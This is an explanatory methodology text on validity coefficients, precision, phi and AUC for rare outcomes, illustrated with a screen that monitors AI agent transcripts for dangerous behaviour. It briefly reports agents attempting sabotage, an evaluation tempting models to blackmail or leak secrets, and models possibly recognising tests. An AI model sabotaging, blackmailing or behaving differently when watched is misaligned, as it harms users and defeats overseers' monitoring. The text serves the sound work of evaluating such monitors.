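# Validity Coefficients and Reporting Measures for Rare Dangerous Behaviour

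## Screens, rare outcomes and the four counts behind every measure

A screen is any test, classifier, monitor or evaluation that uses a score or a flag to pick dangerous cases out of a larger pool. Examples include airport baggage scanners, blood tests for HIV and programs that scan the logs of AI systems for signs of misuse. The outcome is what the screen has to detect or predict, such as an explosive, an infection or misuse. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, list more than a dozen yes-or-no questions of this kind, from whether a person will commit violence to whether an aircraft is fit to fly, and argue that they have enough in common to form one subject.

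Screens for rare outcomes are hard to judge. A screen can catch nearly every dangerous case and still have a low validity coefficient, the correlation that psychologists have traditionally used to evaluate tests. Most of the terms needed to explain why are based on four counts.

Screens make errors because the evidence is usually ambiguous. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In their example, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A clinic using the reading must choose a threshold, the score at or above which the screen flags a case. Any threshold inside the overlap will miss some diseased eyes and flag some healthy ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better evidence can reduce both because it shrinks the overlap. A human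 reviewer who answers only "dangerous" or "fine" also uses a threshold, though it is probably unwritten.

### Why personnel psychologists chose a correlation

An employer knows an applicant's test score on the day of the test but learns only much later whether the applicant can do the job. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual of the field, proposed comparing people's scores statistically with their later success at work, and using that relationship to infer what the test will predict under similar conditions in future. The validity coefficient is the correlation between the scores and the measure of success, which psychologists call the criterion, or outcome.

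The usual formula is Karl Pearson's:

r = Σxy / (N · σx · σy)

Here x is a person's test score minus the average score, y is that person's outcome minus the average outcome, N is the number of people, and σx and σy are the standard deviations of the scores and outcomes, which measure their spread. If people with high scores tend to do well, most of the products xy are positive and r moves towards 1. If scores and outcomes have no linear relationship, the products cancel and r is near 0. A negative r means high scores go with poor outcomes.

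*Procedures in employment psychology* recommends r as a "convenient numerical index". It is convenient because it has no units, so a firm can compare a typing test in words per minute with an interview marked out of ten. Job performance also mostly varies by degree, and r uses all of that variation. In her 1991 chapter *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, Linda Allred accepts success or failure as a criterion but notes that a more precise measure allows better validation.

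Dangerous behaviour is usually recorded as yes or no, and Pearson's formula still works if yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Statisticians call the result a point-biserial correlation when the screen gives a graded score, and the phi coefficient when the screen also gives only a yes or no. In machine learning, the phi coefficient is called the Matthews correlation coefficient.

Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, put the ordinary range of validity coefficients in employment offices and schools at .20 to .50. A popular conversion of the time, 1 − √(1 − r²), turned those values into an "efficiency" of 2% to 13%, which discouraged many testers. Taylor and Russell thought this pessimism was misplaced, because an employer wants to know how many of the people hired will be satisfactory. If half the present staff are satisfactory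 and the firm hires the top 30% of applicants on a test with a coefficient of .50, 74% of the new staff will be satisfactory, compared with 50% without the test.

That is a good argument for looking beyond the coefficient to how the people hired turn out, but the result depends heavily on how common success is. The lowest success rate in Taylor and Russell's tables is 5%. At that rate, if the firm uses the same test and hires only the top 5% of applicants, 24% of those hired are satisfactory. The tables don't cover outcomes anywhere near as rare as one in a thousand.

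A coefficient also doesn't show which errors a test makes. Allred constructs two sets of 1,000 imaginary people, each with a coefficient of .65, and accepts everyone above the same cutoff score. The proportion of correct decisions is also the same in both sets. In the first set, almost nobody accepted goes on to fail, but many of those rejected would have succeeded. In the second, many of those accepted fail, but almost nobody rejected would have succeeded. An employer who must avoid failures should want only the first test, but couldn't identify it from the coefficient or the proportion of correct decisions.

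### One invented example

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks through actions such as running commands or sending messages. A transcript is the record of one such task. In an invented example, a company holds 100,000 transcripts, and the agent did something dangerous in 100 of them. The company's screen flags 90% of the dangerous transcripts and 1% of the harmless ones.

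| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Passed | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The 100 dangerous transcripts are the positive cases, whether or not the screen flagged them. The four inner cells have standard names: 90 true positives, 10 false negatives (misses), 999 false positives (false alarms) and 98,901 true negatives. All the basic measures are ratios of these counts.

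| Measure | What it is the share of | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | all cases that are positive | 100 / 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Sensitivity | positive cases that the screen flags | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| False-negative rate | positive cases that the screen misses | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| False-positive rate | harmless cases that the screen flags | 999 / 99,900 | 1% |
| Specificity | harmless cases that the screen passes | 98,901 / 99,900 | 99% |
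| Precision | flagged cases that are positive | 90 / 1,089 | 8.3% |
| Overall proportion correct | all cases that the screen classifies rightly | 98,991 / 100,000 | 98.99% |

Most of these measures have other names. Sensitivity is also called recall or the true-positive rate. Precision is also called the positive predictive value, and *A Brief Primer on Test Accuracy Statistics and Related Matters*, a guide for forensic psychologists, calls it positive predictive power. Many people call the overall proportion correct "accuracy". "Prevalence" is another word for the base rate.

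Two of the rows repeat information, because the false-negative rate is 1 minus sensitivity and specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate. Swets and colleagues therefore use only the true-positive and false-positive probabilities, both measured at the same threshold. In their mammography illustration, a radiologist who acts on any estimated cancer probability above .05 detects 80% of cancers and wrongly alarms 20% of healthy women. Lowering the threshold to .02 raises those figures to 95% and 50%, although the quality of the evidence is the same. Readers can therefore learn very little about a screen from its sensitivity unless they also know its false-positive rate at that threshold.

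Depending on the denominator, the 90 caught transcripts in the table are 90% of the dangerous transcripts, 8.3% of the flagged ones or 0.09% of all transcripts. Confusing the 90% with the 8.3% is an old mistake. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen saw their clinical colleagues make it in 1955, when they treated the probability of a sign given a diagnosis as if it were the probability of the diagnosis given the sign.

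The same mistake is easy to make with false alarms, especially because two different measures have similar names. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of weather forecasters, defines a false alarm rate and a false alarm ratio. The rate divides false alarms by all the occasions when nothing happened, and the ratio divides them by all the alarms. In the guide's made-up year of rain forecasts, the rate is 15% and the ratio is 32%. For the agent transcripts, the rate is 1% and the ratio is 91.7%. A reader who hears "1% false alarms" may expect one alarm in a hundred to be wrong, when about 92 in a hundred are.

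The overall proportion correct is the least useful figure in the table for a rare danger because, as JWGFVR warns, the most common category dominates it. A screen that never flags anything would be right about all 99,900 harmless transcripts and score 99.9%, higher than the 98.99% scored by a screen that catches nine in ten dangerous cases.

Meehl and Rosen used this kind of comparison to test psychological instruments, counting one as useful only if it allowed more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. They had good reason to insist on this, because published studies of such instruments virtually never reported base rates. The screen for agent transcripts fails their test, since it makes 1,009 errors and the never-flag rule makes 100. But the test is only appropriate if an unnecessary look at a harmless transcript is as bad as a missed dangerous one, and for most dangers worth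 screening for, the miss is worse.

All of this also assumes that someone knows which transcripts were dangerous. In an invented example, the writer decides. In real work, the "outcome" is a label from a reviewer, an investigation or another test, and the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) puts the quality of that measure ahead of the strength of any correlation with it. The American military services, for instance, traditionally validated their aptitude test against training results, which were relevant to a soldier's job but did not measure performance in it. They did so partly because those data were available.

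Labelling errors also matter more when the outcome is rare. If reviewers wrongly marked one harmless transcript in a thousand as dangerous, they would add about 100 false cases to the 100 real ones, and about half of the transcripts labelled dangerous would be harmless. Weather forecasters mostly ignore errors in their observations, which JWGFVR justifies on the grounds that these are often much smaller than the errors in the forecasts, but an evaluator can't assume the same of labelling errors when the outcome is this rare.

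### Four meanings of "hit rate"

Different fields use "hit rate" for at least four quantities. Here is what each would be for the same screen on the same transcripts.

| "Hit rate" as | Where the usage occurs | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | weather forecasting, signal detection | 90% |
| Overall proportion correct | statistical classification of people into groups | 98.99% |
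| Precision | research on police searches | 8.3% |
| Base rate | personnel selection, in some teaching material | 0.1% |

JWGFVR lists "hit rate" as another name for the probability of detection, which is sensitivity. Researchers who study police stops usually mean by it the share of searches that turn up contraband, a form of precision. They use precision because they cannot calculate sensitivity without knowing what was in the cars that officers did not search.

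One of the four meanings of "hit rate" is the base rate. William Revelle's course slides, the Personality Project's *Validity*, give the formula "Hit Rate = Valid Positive + False Negative", where the terms on the right are proportions of all cases. For the transcripts, the sum is 0.09% plus 0.01%, or 0.1%. A hit in this sense is a person who would succeed, whether or not the test picked that person out, so the figure does not measure how well the test works. This does no harm within selection research, since the slides state the formula. Out of context, a "hit rate of 90%" could describe an excellent detector or a pool in which nearly everyone is a positive case.

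An evaluator therefore has to either define the term, preferably by writing out the numerator and denominator, or avoid it, which is easier.

### How often it happens, and how well the screen detects it

People muddle the word because they confuse two questions, how often a system behaves dangerously and how well a screen detects the behaviour when it occurs. The first depends on the system and the tasks people give it, and the second depends on the screen. In the example the answers are 0.1% and 90%, and neither can be worked out from the other.

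Suppose that in next month's 100,000 transcripts the screen catches 45 dangerous cases instead of 90. The agents may have improved, so that only 50 transcripts were dangerous and the screen caught nine in ten as before. Or there may have been 100 dangerous transcripts again, of which the screen missed 55. The company's dashboard would show the same drop in either case.

The number of flags is also an unreliable guide to how often dangerous behaviour occurs. The screen flags 1,089 transcripts when only 100 are dangerous, so the flag rate overstates the rate of dangerous behaviour almost elevenfold. Forecasters call this ratio of predicted to actual events the frequency bias. It is 1.14 in JWGFVR's rain example and 10.89 here. Even a perfect value of 1 would not show that the screen flagged the right transcripts, because a screen that flagged 100 harmless transcripts and none of the dangerous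 ones would also score 1.

A frequency can also be mistaken for evidence about a monitor. A team that puts an agent through a thousand tempting situations and counts its attempts at sabotage has measured how often it attempts sabotage in those situations. The count is not evidence that a monitor would have noticed the attempts. If the team then retrains the agent until sabotage is ten times rarer, the lower frequency does not by itself change the monitor's sensitivity, though sensitivity may well change if the remaining attempts are the subtle ones.

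A validity coefficient mixes the two questions. It measures how closely the screen's results and the outcome vary together, so both must vary. Two things commonly remove that variation. The first is a rare outcome. When 999 of every 1,000 transcripts are harmless, the outcome is nearly constant, and the correlation falls even if the screen's error rates stay the same. The second is filtering before the study begins, as when an earlier check has removed the most blatant cases. The psychometrician Harold Gulliksen noted that selecting people on the test lowers the coefficient, and that selecting them on the outcome lowers it similarly.

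## Why the correlation falls when positive cases are few

In the invented example, the phi coefficient between the screen's flags and dangerous behaviour is 0.27. If half the company's transcripts were dangerous and the screen's error rates stayed the same, phi would be 0.89. Someone who saw only the two coefficients would probably think they came from different screens.

### A rare outcome barely varies

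With outcomes of 1 and 0 as before, the average outcome is simply the base rate, p. Each dangerous transcript is 1 − p above that average and each harmless one is p below it. The variance is the average of the squared distances:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is largest at a base rate of 50%, where it is 0.25. At 0.1% it is 0.000999, about 250 times smaller.

Suppose the screen gives each transcript a graded suspicion score, and the scores have the same standard deviation among dangerous transcripts as among harmless ones. The difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by that standard deviation, is d, which psychologists call Cohen's d or the standardised mean difference. It doesn't depend on how many transcripts are in each group.

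The correlation does depend on that. It is the covariance of score and outcome divided by their two standard deviations, and p enters all three. Dangerous transcripts score on average (1 − p)d above the overall mean. They make up a share p of the pool, and harmless transcripts have an outcome of 0, so the covariance is p(1 − p)d. The outcome's variance is p(1 − p), as above. The variance of the scores is 1 within the groups, plus p(1 − p)d² because the groups have different averages. Putting these together:

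r = p(1 − p)d / √(p(1 − p) × (1 + p(1 − p)d²)) = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

The point-biserial correlation is r = d/√(d² + 1/(p(1 − p))), where p is the base rate and d is the standardized mean difference between positive and negative cases. When p is small, 1/(p(1 − p)) is far larger than d², so r is roughly d√p. With d fixed, each tenfold drop in the base rate then divides the correlation by about three.

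The example gives error rates rather than scores, but d can be calculated from them if the scores are normally distributed. The threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, since 1% of harmless transcripts exceed it, and 1.28 below the dangerous average, since 90% of dangerous transcripts exceed it. The two averages are therefore 3.61 standard deviations apart, a very large d by the standards of psychology. With this d, r is 0.87 at a base rate of 50% and 0.11 at a base rate of 0.1%.

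### The same calculation for a flag

A flag is also a 1 or a 0. Dangerous transcripts have an average flag of 0.90, which is the sensitivity, and harmless ones have an average of 0.01, which is the false-positive rate. The covariance is therefore p(1 − p) times the difference between those two rates. If Q is the share of all transcripts that the screen flags, the variance of the flag is Q(1 − Q), and

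phi = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × √(p(1 − p) / (Q(1 − Q)))

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) derives the same formula, with the first factor written as 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. In the example this factor is always 0.89, so the correlation changes only through the square root. At a base rate of 50%, the screen flags 45.5% of transcripts, the variances of the flag and the outcome are nearly equal, and the square root is about 1. As dangerous transcripts become rarer, the share flagged falls toward 1% but no lower, because the screen still flags 1% of the harmless ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, the flag's variance is about eleven times the outcome's, and the square root is 0.30.

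| Base rate | Share flagged | r (graded score) | phi (flag) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.995 |
| 1% | 1.89% | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.995 |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.995 |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.995 |

The last column is the probability that a random dangerous transcript scores higher than a random harmless one. It is the same in every row because each comparison uses one transcript from each group, regardless of the groups' sizes.

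At low base rates the flag has a higher correlation than the score it came from, even though the threshold discards information. Most of that information concerns differences among harmless transcripts. Their scores spread over several standard deviations, and because none of that spread corresponds to any difference in outcome, it lowers the score's Pearson correlation. The flag removes the spread for 99% of these transcripts by setting them all to 0. A team that reports 0.11 for its monitor's scores and another that reports 0.27 for its monitor's flags may therefore have identical monitors.

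For this screen, phi peaks at 0.91 when about a quarter of the transcripts are dangerous, although the variance formula might suggest a peak at 50%. Phi is slightly higher at a base rate of 10% than at 50%, though both values round to 0.89. If s is the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the peak is where p/(1 − p) equals √(f(1 − f) / (s(1 − s))), which is at 50% only if the screen makes both kinds of error at the same rate. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) explains that phi can fall as positives become more common because a pass becomes less reliable, even though precision improves. In the example, one passed transcript in about 9,900 is dangerous at a base rate of 0.1%, and about one in eleven at 50%.

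The phi coefficient depends on prevalence, so a value from a balanced test set, half dangerous and half harmless, can't be used as the value for deployment. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) lists this dependence as a drawback because it hinders comparison between datasets. An evaluator who knows the sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the base rate in deployment can still recompute phi for that setting.

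### How high phi could have gone

Phi can reach 1 only if the screen flags exactly as many cases as there are positives. The company has 100 dangerous transcripts and 1,089 flags, so even if every dangerous transcript were among the flagged ones, 989 flags would still be wrong. That best possible table sets the ceiling. When the screen flags more cases than are positive,

maximum phi = √(p(1 − Q) / (Q(1 − p)))

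In the example, the highest correlation attainable with that number of flags is 0.30. The actual correlation of 0.27 is about 90% of that maximum, which sounds much better than 0.27.

Warrens (2008), in *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables*, shows that dividing phi by its ceiling gives Loevinger's H, and that rescaling several other measures of agreement in the same way also gives H. H suits some problems. For example, if two test items differ in difficulty, a psychologist may want to call the association perfect whenever everyone who passes the hard item also passes the easy one. But Warrens doesn't think this is desirable in every field. When two observers judge the same people and one sees a trait far more often than the other, they disagree, and a measure of agreement arguably should count that disagreement.

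A screen that flags eleven times as many transcripts as are dangerous looks more like the second case. For such a screen, H equals (sensitivity − Q) / (1 − Q), which is almost the same as sensitivity when the flag rate is low. This is why the answer was 90%. If the screen wrongly flagged 10% of harmless transcripts instead of 1%, it would raise 9,990 false alarms and precision would drop below 1%. Phi would still be 89% of its ceiling, because the ceiling would also fall, to about 0.09.

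The comparison with the ceiling is fair if something outside the screen fixes the number of flags. A company whose reviewers can read 1,089 transcripts a month would presumably flag that many whatever the screen was like, and could reasonably ask how well the screen had chosen them. But if the developers chose the threshold themselves, that choice is partly why the ceiling is low.

### Suicide, dementia and prison records

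Psychologists face the same problem whenever they study rare conditions. *When effect sizes disagree* (McGrath and Meyer, 2006) converts d to r for the values that the statistician Jacob Cohen labelled large, medium and small.

| d | r at a base rate of 50% | r at 25% | r at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (large) | .37 | .33 | .11 |
| 0.50 (medium) | .24 | .21 | .07 |
| 0.20 (small) | .10 | .09 | .03 |

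When positive cases are few, a difference that counts as large when measured by d can become a correlation that most readers would call small. Base rates of 2% or lower are not unusual, and schizophrenia, panic disorder and bipolar disorder all have them in the general population. Neuropsychological tests for dementia separate patients from healthy people by a d of 1.87. This corresponds to a correlation of .68 if half the people tested have dementia, but only .30 among people over 65, of whom about 3% have it.

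Their rarest example is suicide. The Beck Hopelessness Scale is a questionnaire about pessimism, and researchers followed psychiatric patients who had completed it. About 1.3% killed themselves. The average correlation between score and suicide was .077, while d was 0.727. Had half the patients died by suicide, the same separation would have given a correlation of .341. (The formula above gives .082 from the average base rate and average d. McGrath and Meyer converted each study before averaging, so a small difference is expected.)

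They draw two conclusions from the correlation of .077. In absolute terms, the scale predicts suicide badly, because most people with high scores don't kill themselves. Compared with other attempts to predict something this rare, it does fairly well. For this comparison, they convert Cohen's benchmarks for d into correlations at the study's base rate of 1.3%, which gives .023 for a small effect, .057 for a medium one and .090 for a large one. They describe the scale's d of 0.727 as large, which is slightly generous, since it is well above medium but below Cohen's 0.80, just as .077 is below .090.

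Canadian prison records show how much base rates can affect correlations across a whole instrument. When someone starts a federal sentence, a parole officer or caseworker answers 109 yes-or-no items about the person's offences, then rates their overall risk as low, moderate or high. Records for 60,415 offenders assessed between 1997 and 2012 give the correlation between each item and the overall rating, each based on at least 53,792 people. The base rate, or share of people to whom an item applied, ranged from 0.2% to 99.7%.

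The further an item's base rate is from 50%, the lower those correlations tend to be (r = −.81). This distance from 50% accounts for about two-thirds of the variance among the 109 coefficients. Items with base rates below 10% or above 90% generally have correlations no higher than about .20. For the same items, distance from 50% correlates only −.30 with d and −.19 with AUC.

About half the offenders had a previous violent offence, and this item has a correlation of .40 with the risk rating and an AUC of .71. Only 0.6% had a previous offence against a disabled or infirm victim, and this item has a correlation of .06, but an AUC of .72 and a d of 0.82. An analyst who removed items with low correlations would drop the second item, although by AUC it separates risk ratings as well as the first. By the usual benchmarks, 31 of the 109 items have a trivial correlation, but only 12 have a trivial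 AUC.

The items differ in content as well as frequency, so these figures don't isolate the effect of base rate. Some rare items may have less influence on the rating, which could explain why even AUC is slightly related to base rate. The yes-or-no variable is also an item and the graded variable is the officer's own judgement, so we can't tell from these records whether either predicts future crime. But the arithmetic is the same whichever variable is rare, and the records leave little doubt that it can be the main influence on the correlations in a table of real results.

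### Artefact or fair warning

Methodologists disagree about whether a measure should fall when positive cases are few. Some treat the fall as an artefact: neither the screen nor the separation between the groups has changed, so the drop from 0.89 to 0.27 mostly reflects the mix of cases in the pool. *Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table* describes phi's limitations as a measure of association as well known. According to McGrath and Meyer, Lipsey and Wilson's guide to meta-analysis recommends d without qualification when the groups are very unequal in size, and Hunter and Schmidt's recommends adjusting the correlation.

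McGrath and Meyer give some examples that are difficult for defenders of r. In one dataset, 24 students faked insanity on a personality inventory, 28 faked symptoms to get into hospital, and 432 real patients answered as usual. Across eight indicators of faking, the average correlation was .39 when the first group of fakers was compared with the patients, and .49 for the second group. Pooling the two groups of fakers raised the average correlation to .54, above both separate values, because it doubled the base rate of faking. The average d for the pooled group was 2.20, between the separate values of 1.98 and 2.39.

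Obesity is another example. More than half of American adults are overweight. If that share keeps growing, the correlation between being overweight and its medical complications will fall, even as the problem becomes more important.

The artefact camp has a good case in the agent example too. With the screen, the company's reviewers would find 90 of the 100 dangerous transcripts by reading 1,089 instead of 100,000, even though a correlation of 0.11 sounds low enough to justify scrapping it. A flagged transcript is about 83 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. McGrath and Meyer's adjustment to the benchmarks would make a correlation of about 0.025 "large" at this base rate, and the screen's is more than four times that.

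Defenders of the correlation reply that rare events are harder to predict, and that a measure ought to reflect this. A textbook passage that McGrath and Meyer quote uses smoking as an example. Smokers are about 11 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, but the correlation between smoking and lung cancer is only about .10, since most people in both groups never get the disease. According to the textbook, this low correlation is not an artefact, because anyone who predicted lung cancer for every smoker would usually be wrong.

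Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves that a flag's phi approaches the square root of precision times sensitivity as the number of true negatives grows. Ecologists had noticed this decades earlier and described it in different terms. In the example, precision is 8.3% and sensitivity is 90%, so the square root of their product is 0.273, and phi is 0.271. Phi is low almost entirely because of the 999 false alarms, each of which somebody has to read.

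Rarity alone therefore doesn't lower phi. Suppose the company adds 900,000 transcripts of trivial tasks, such as converting a date, and the screen correctly passes them all. The base rate drops to 0.01%, but phi rises slightly, from 0.271 to 0.273. In the earlier table, phi was 0.09 at the same base rate because the screen falsely flagged the usual 1% of the extra harmless transcripts. Adding the trivial transcripts also cuts the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, which a careless reader would mistake for an improvement in the screen, so phi is less misleading here. Ecologists like this property for a similar reason. Crall cites the argument that surveying swamps and cities as well shouldn't change a comparison of where two meadow flowers grow.

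The defenders also argue from statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. McGrath and Meyer give the relative loss from unequal groups as 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is one group's share of the cases, though strictly this is a loss of effective sample size. The loss is 81% when one group has 5% of the cases, and 99.6% at a base rate of 0.1%. At that base rate, the company's 100,000 transcripts give about as precise an estimate of the difference between the groups' average scores as 400 transcripts split evenly. The correlation falls along with the power of the test, but d does not reflect this loss.

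This matters less in the example than it sounds. With a gap of 3.61, even the equivalent of 400 transcripts is plenty to show that the scores are related to danger. The usual test statistic is about 36, and 2 would normally be enough. But 100 positive cases are much less adequate for estimating the sensitivity precisely, and r doesn't help with this because it doesn't include the number of positive cases. An evaluator who is worried about having too few positive cases should report how many there were.

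The more serious objection to phi is that it weights misses against false alarms in a ratio nobody chose. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* shows this with 100 positive and 900 negative cases. A classifier that misses half the positives and raises no false alarms has a phi of .69. One that catches every positive but wrongly flags half the negatives has a phi of .30, although the two error rates sum to 50% in both cases. For the same total, phi is higher when a classifier's decisions are split more unevenly between positive and negative. The paper argues that how often a system makes a given decision is neither good nor bad in itself, and recommends giving each type of error an explicit weight instead.

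The problem gets worse when positives are rarer. A second screen might flag only 12 transcripts, ten dangerous and two harmless. It would miss 90 of the 100 dangerous transcripts, yet its phi would be 0.29, higher than the 0.27 of the company's screen, which misses ten. A team that tuned its monitor to maximise phi could end up with the screen that misses 90.

The fall in phi reflects a real drop in how far a flag can be trusted in this particular pool. But it is a bad basis for rejecting a screen, or for choosing between two, when missing a case is much worse than wasting a review. The low r for graded scores is harder to defend, since much of it comes from differences among harmless transcripts that no reviewer would act on. McGrath and Meyer suggest r for judging a predictor in a real setting, if it is calculated at that setting's base rate, and d for the size of a difference between groups.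 They also see merit in reporting both. For a screen for dangerous behaviour, reporting both still leaves out the most important number, which is how many cases the screen missed.

### When the behaviour never occurs

As the base rate approaches zero, phi approaches zero. If there are no positive cases, the outcome has no variance and the formula for phi divides zero by zero. The same happens if the screen never flags anything. *The Dutch Draw* (2022), which sets out baselines for such measures, notes that phi is undefined whenever its denominator is zero.

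Some current AI evaluations produce no positive cases for some models. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked language models to predict how often they would misbehave under various conditions and correlated the predictions with their actual behaviour. They used nine evaluations and 12 model set-ups, counting the same model with and without extra reasoning as two. In nine combinations of model and evaluation, the model never misbehaved under any test condition, so there was nothing to correlate. Five of the nine came from an evaluation that tempts an agent to commit blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die. It has 24 conditions with 20 runs each, so each of those five set-ups completed 480 runs without misbehaving.

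Blandfort and Pawar left these combinations out of their averages. They removed another six because the measured rates were too noisy to rank the conditions reliably. When a model's predictions were constant but its behaviour varied, they kept the combination and scored the prediction zero. The same distinction makes sense for screens. A screen that flags nothing when dangerous transcripts exist has failed, and a score of zero is fair. But if there were no dangerous transcripts to catch, a zero would look like evidence that the screen doesn't work.

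Leaving such cases out biases the sample, since they are the best-behaved. The average correlation in *Strangers to Themselves* covers only models that misbehaved often enough to measure, although Blandfort and Pawar found that the remaining frontier-model results were as measurable as those of smaller models. They also warn that a perfect record may mean that a model recognised the test and behaved accordingly. If a monitor were tested on those 480 clean runs, the evaluator could not calculate its correlation or sensitivity but could still count its false alarms.

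## Checking whether the cases were filtered before the study

So far the company has tested its screen on every transcript it holds. In practice, an evaluator often receives only the transcripts that passed an earlier check, which has probably removed many of the easiest cases to detect. Psychologists call the resulting loss of variation restriction of range. It can lower a correlation as much as a rare outcome does, and it is harder to notice because the data contain no record of the missing cases.

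### How selection lowers a correlation

Restriction is direct when selection into the study depends on the screen's score. A firm that hires on a test and then correlates its employees' scores with their performance has this problem, because it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Restriction is indirect when selection depends on something related to the score, as when a firm hires by interview and only later gives its staff the test. Cases can also be missing because of their outcome. If a firm studies only people who have stayed for two years, it misses many of those who performed badly.

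Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, simulated three kinds of selection with 5,000 imaginary people whose test scores and performance correlate at .60. When they kept only the top half on the test, the correlation fell to .398. Keeping the top half on performance gave .412. Selecting indirectly, on a third measure that correlated .90 with the test, gave .414. Direct selection leaves a sharp edge in a scatterplot, but indirect selection only makes the cloud of points a little tighter, so an analyst could easily miss it.

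Selecting cases by a yes-or-no outcome can raise the correlation rather than lower it, as happens when a test set is balanced between positive and negative cases. A bigger problem is that positive cases are often discovered because they were blatant. A screen tested only on incidents that customers complained about will probably look better than it is.

Selection can also reverse a comparison between two screening tests. In another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, a firm hires on test Z alone and later compares it with test X, which correlates .50 with Z.

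| Share of applicants hired on Z | Correlation of Z with performance | Correlation of X with performance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | .50 | .45 |
| 70% | .38 | .37 |
| 60% | .35 | .36 |
| 30% | .29 | .33 |
| 5% | .21 | .30 |

Z is the better test, but it looks worse when the firm hires 60% of applicants or fewer. A company would make the same mistake if it used only transcripts that its current monitor had passed to compare that monitor with a proposed replacement.

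### Removing the flagged transcripts

Suppose the company deletes all 1,089 flagged transcripts once its reviewers have dealt with them, and an evaluator tests the same score on the 98,911 that remain, ten of which are dangerous. The score's correlation with danger falls from 0.11 to 0.02.

Some of this fall comes from the lower base rate, which is now 0.01%. We can see how much by comparing it with the fall that would have occurred if a disk failure had destroyed 90 dangerous transcripts at random.

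| | All transcripts | 90 dangerous ones lost at random | All flagged ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 99,900 | 98,901 |
| Average score of dangerous transcripts | 3.61 | 3.61 | 1.85 |
| r | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| AUC | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.964 |

(The scores are normally distributed, as before, and measured in standard deviations from the harmless average. The middle column shows expected values.)

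The disk failure doesn't affect AUC because the ten surviving dangerous transcripts are typical of the original 100, but the filter removes the 90 with the highest scores. It also removes the 999 highest-scoring harmless transcripts, but they are only 1% of their group, so the harmless average hardly changes. The two groups' scores are therefore closer together, and the chance that a random dangerous transcript scores below a random harmless one rises from 0.5% to 3.6%.

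A low base rate therefore doesn't distort AUC, but a filter related to the score can. Even so, AUC is much less misleading here than r. An AUC of 0.964 means that the ten missed transcripts score higher, on average, than about 96% of the remaining harmless ones, so a lower threshold would catch some of them. Testing the flag instead of the score would be more misleading than either measure, because no transcript in the filtered sample reaches the old threshold. The evaluator would record a sensitivity of zero for a screen that catches nine in ten dangerous transcripts.

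The filtered sample of 98,911 transcripts is suitable for testing a second screen if the company plans to run that screen on whatever the current one passes, but it is the wrong sample for judging the current screen.

### Tracing how each case entered the sample

Studies of the same two measures can select people in completely different ways. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues describe this for research on ability tests and job interviews in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Some researchers gave both to every applicant, so the range of scores was not restricted. Others interviewed only applicants who had done well on the ability test, which restricted ability scores directly and interview scores indirectly. Others tested existing staff, so the restriction depended on how the employer had hired them. An earlier review sorted the studies by these routes and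 corrected each group separately, but few later reviews did the same.

An evaluator of a screen for dangerous behaviour can trace the cases in a similar way:

1. Describe the pool in which the screen will work, such as every task the agent carries out for outside customers.
2. List every step between that pool and the dataset, with the number of cases before and after it. Include steps that nobody thinks of as filters, such as requests the agent refused, runs that crashed, logs deleted after 30 days and transcripts that a labeller skipped as unclear.
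3. For each step, find out whether a case stayed because of the screen's score, something related to the score, the outcome or chance. If the screen's score was one of several ingredients in the decision, treat the restriction as potentially large. With three measures that correlate only .25 with one another, each still correlates .71 with their total.
4. Compare the standard deviation of the score before and after each step, if the earlier scores still exist.
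5. Report results separately for cases that arrived by different routes.
6. Try to recover a random sample of the cases that each step removed, and run the screen on them.

Step 4 needs real scores, because the share of cases that passed a filter is a poor guide to how much the filter narrowed the spread of scores. Sackett and colleagues report that 174 American colleges and universities offered places to 62% of applicants on average. If the colleges had chosen only by scores on the SAT, an admissions test, the standard deviation of applicants' scores would have been 1.54 times that of enrolled students' scores. It was actually 1.2 times as large, because colleges also consider other things and not everyone accepts an offer.

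The most common filter in studies of monitors may be labelling only the cases that the screen flagged, which means the evaluator cannot count the dangerous cases it missed.

### Correcting the coefficient

If an evaluator knows how much the spread of scores has shrunk, a formula that Pearson published in 1903 estimates the correlation in the full pool. Psychologists usually call it Thorndike's Case 2:

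r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation in the restricted sample, r′ is the estimate for the full pool, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the full pool divided by that in the restricted sample. If r is 0.25 and u is 2, then r′ = 0.5 / √1.1875, or 0.46.

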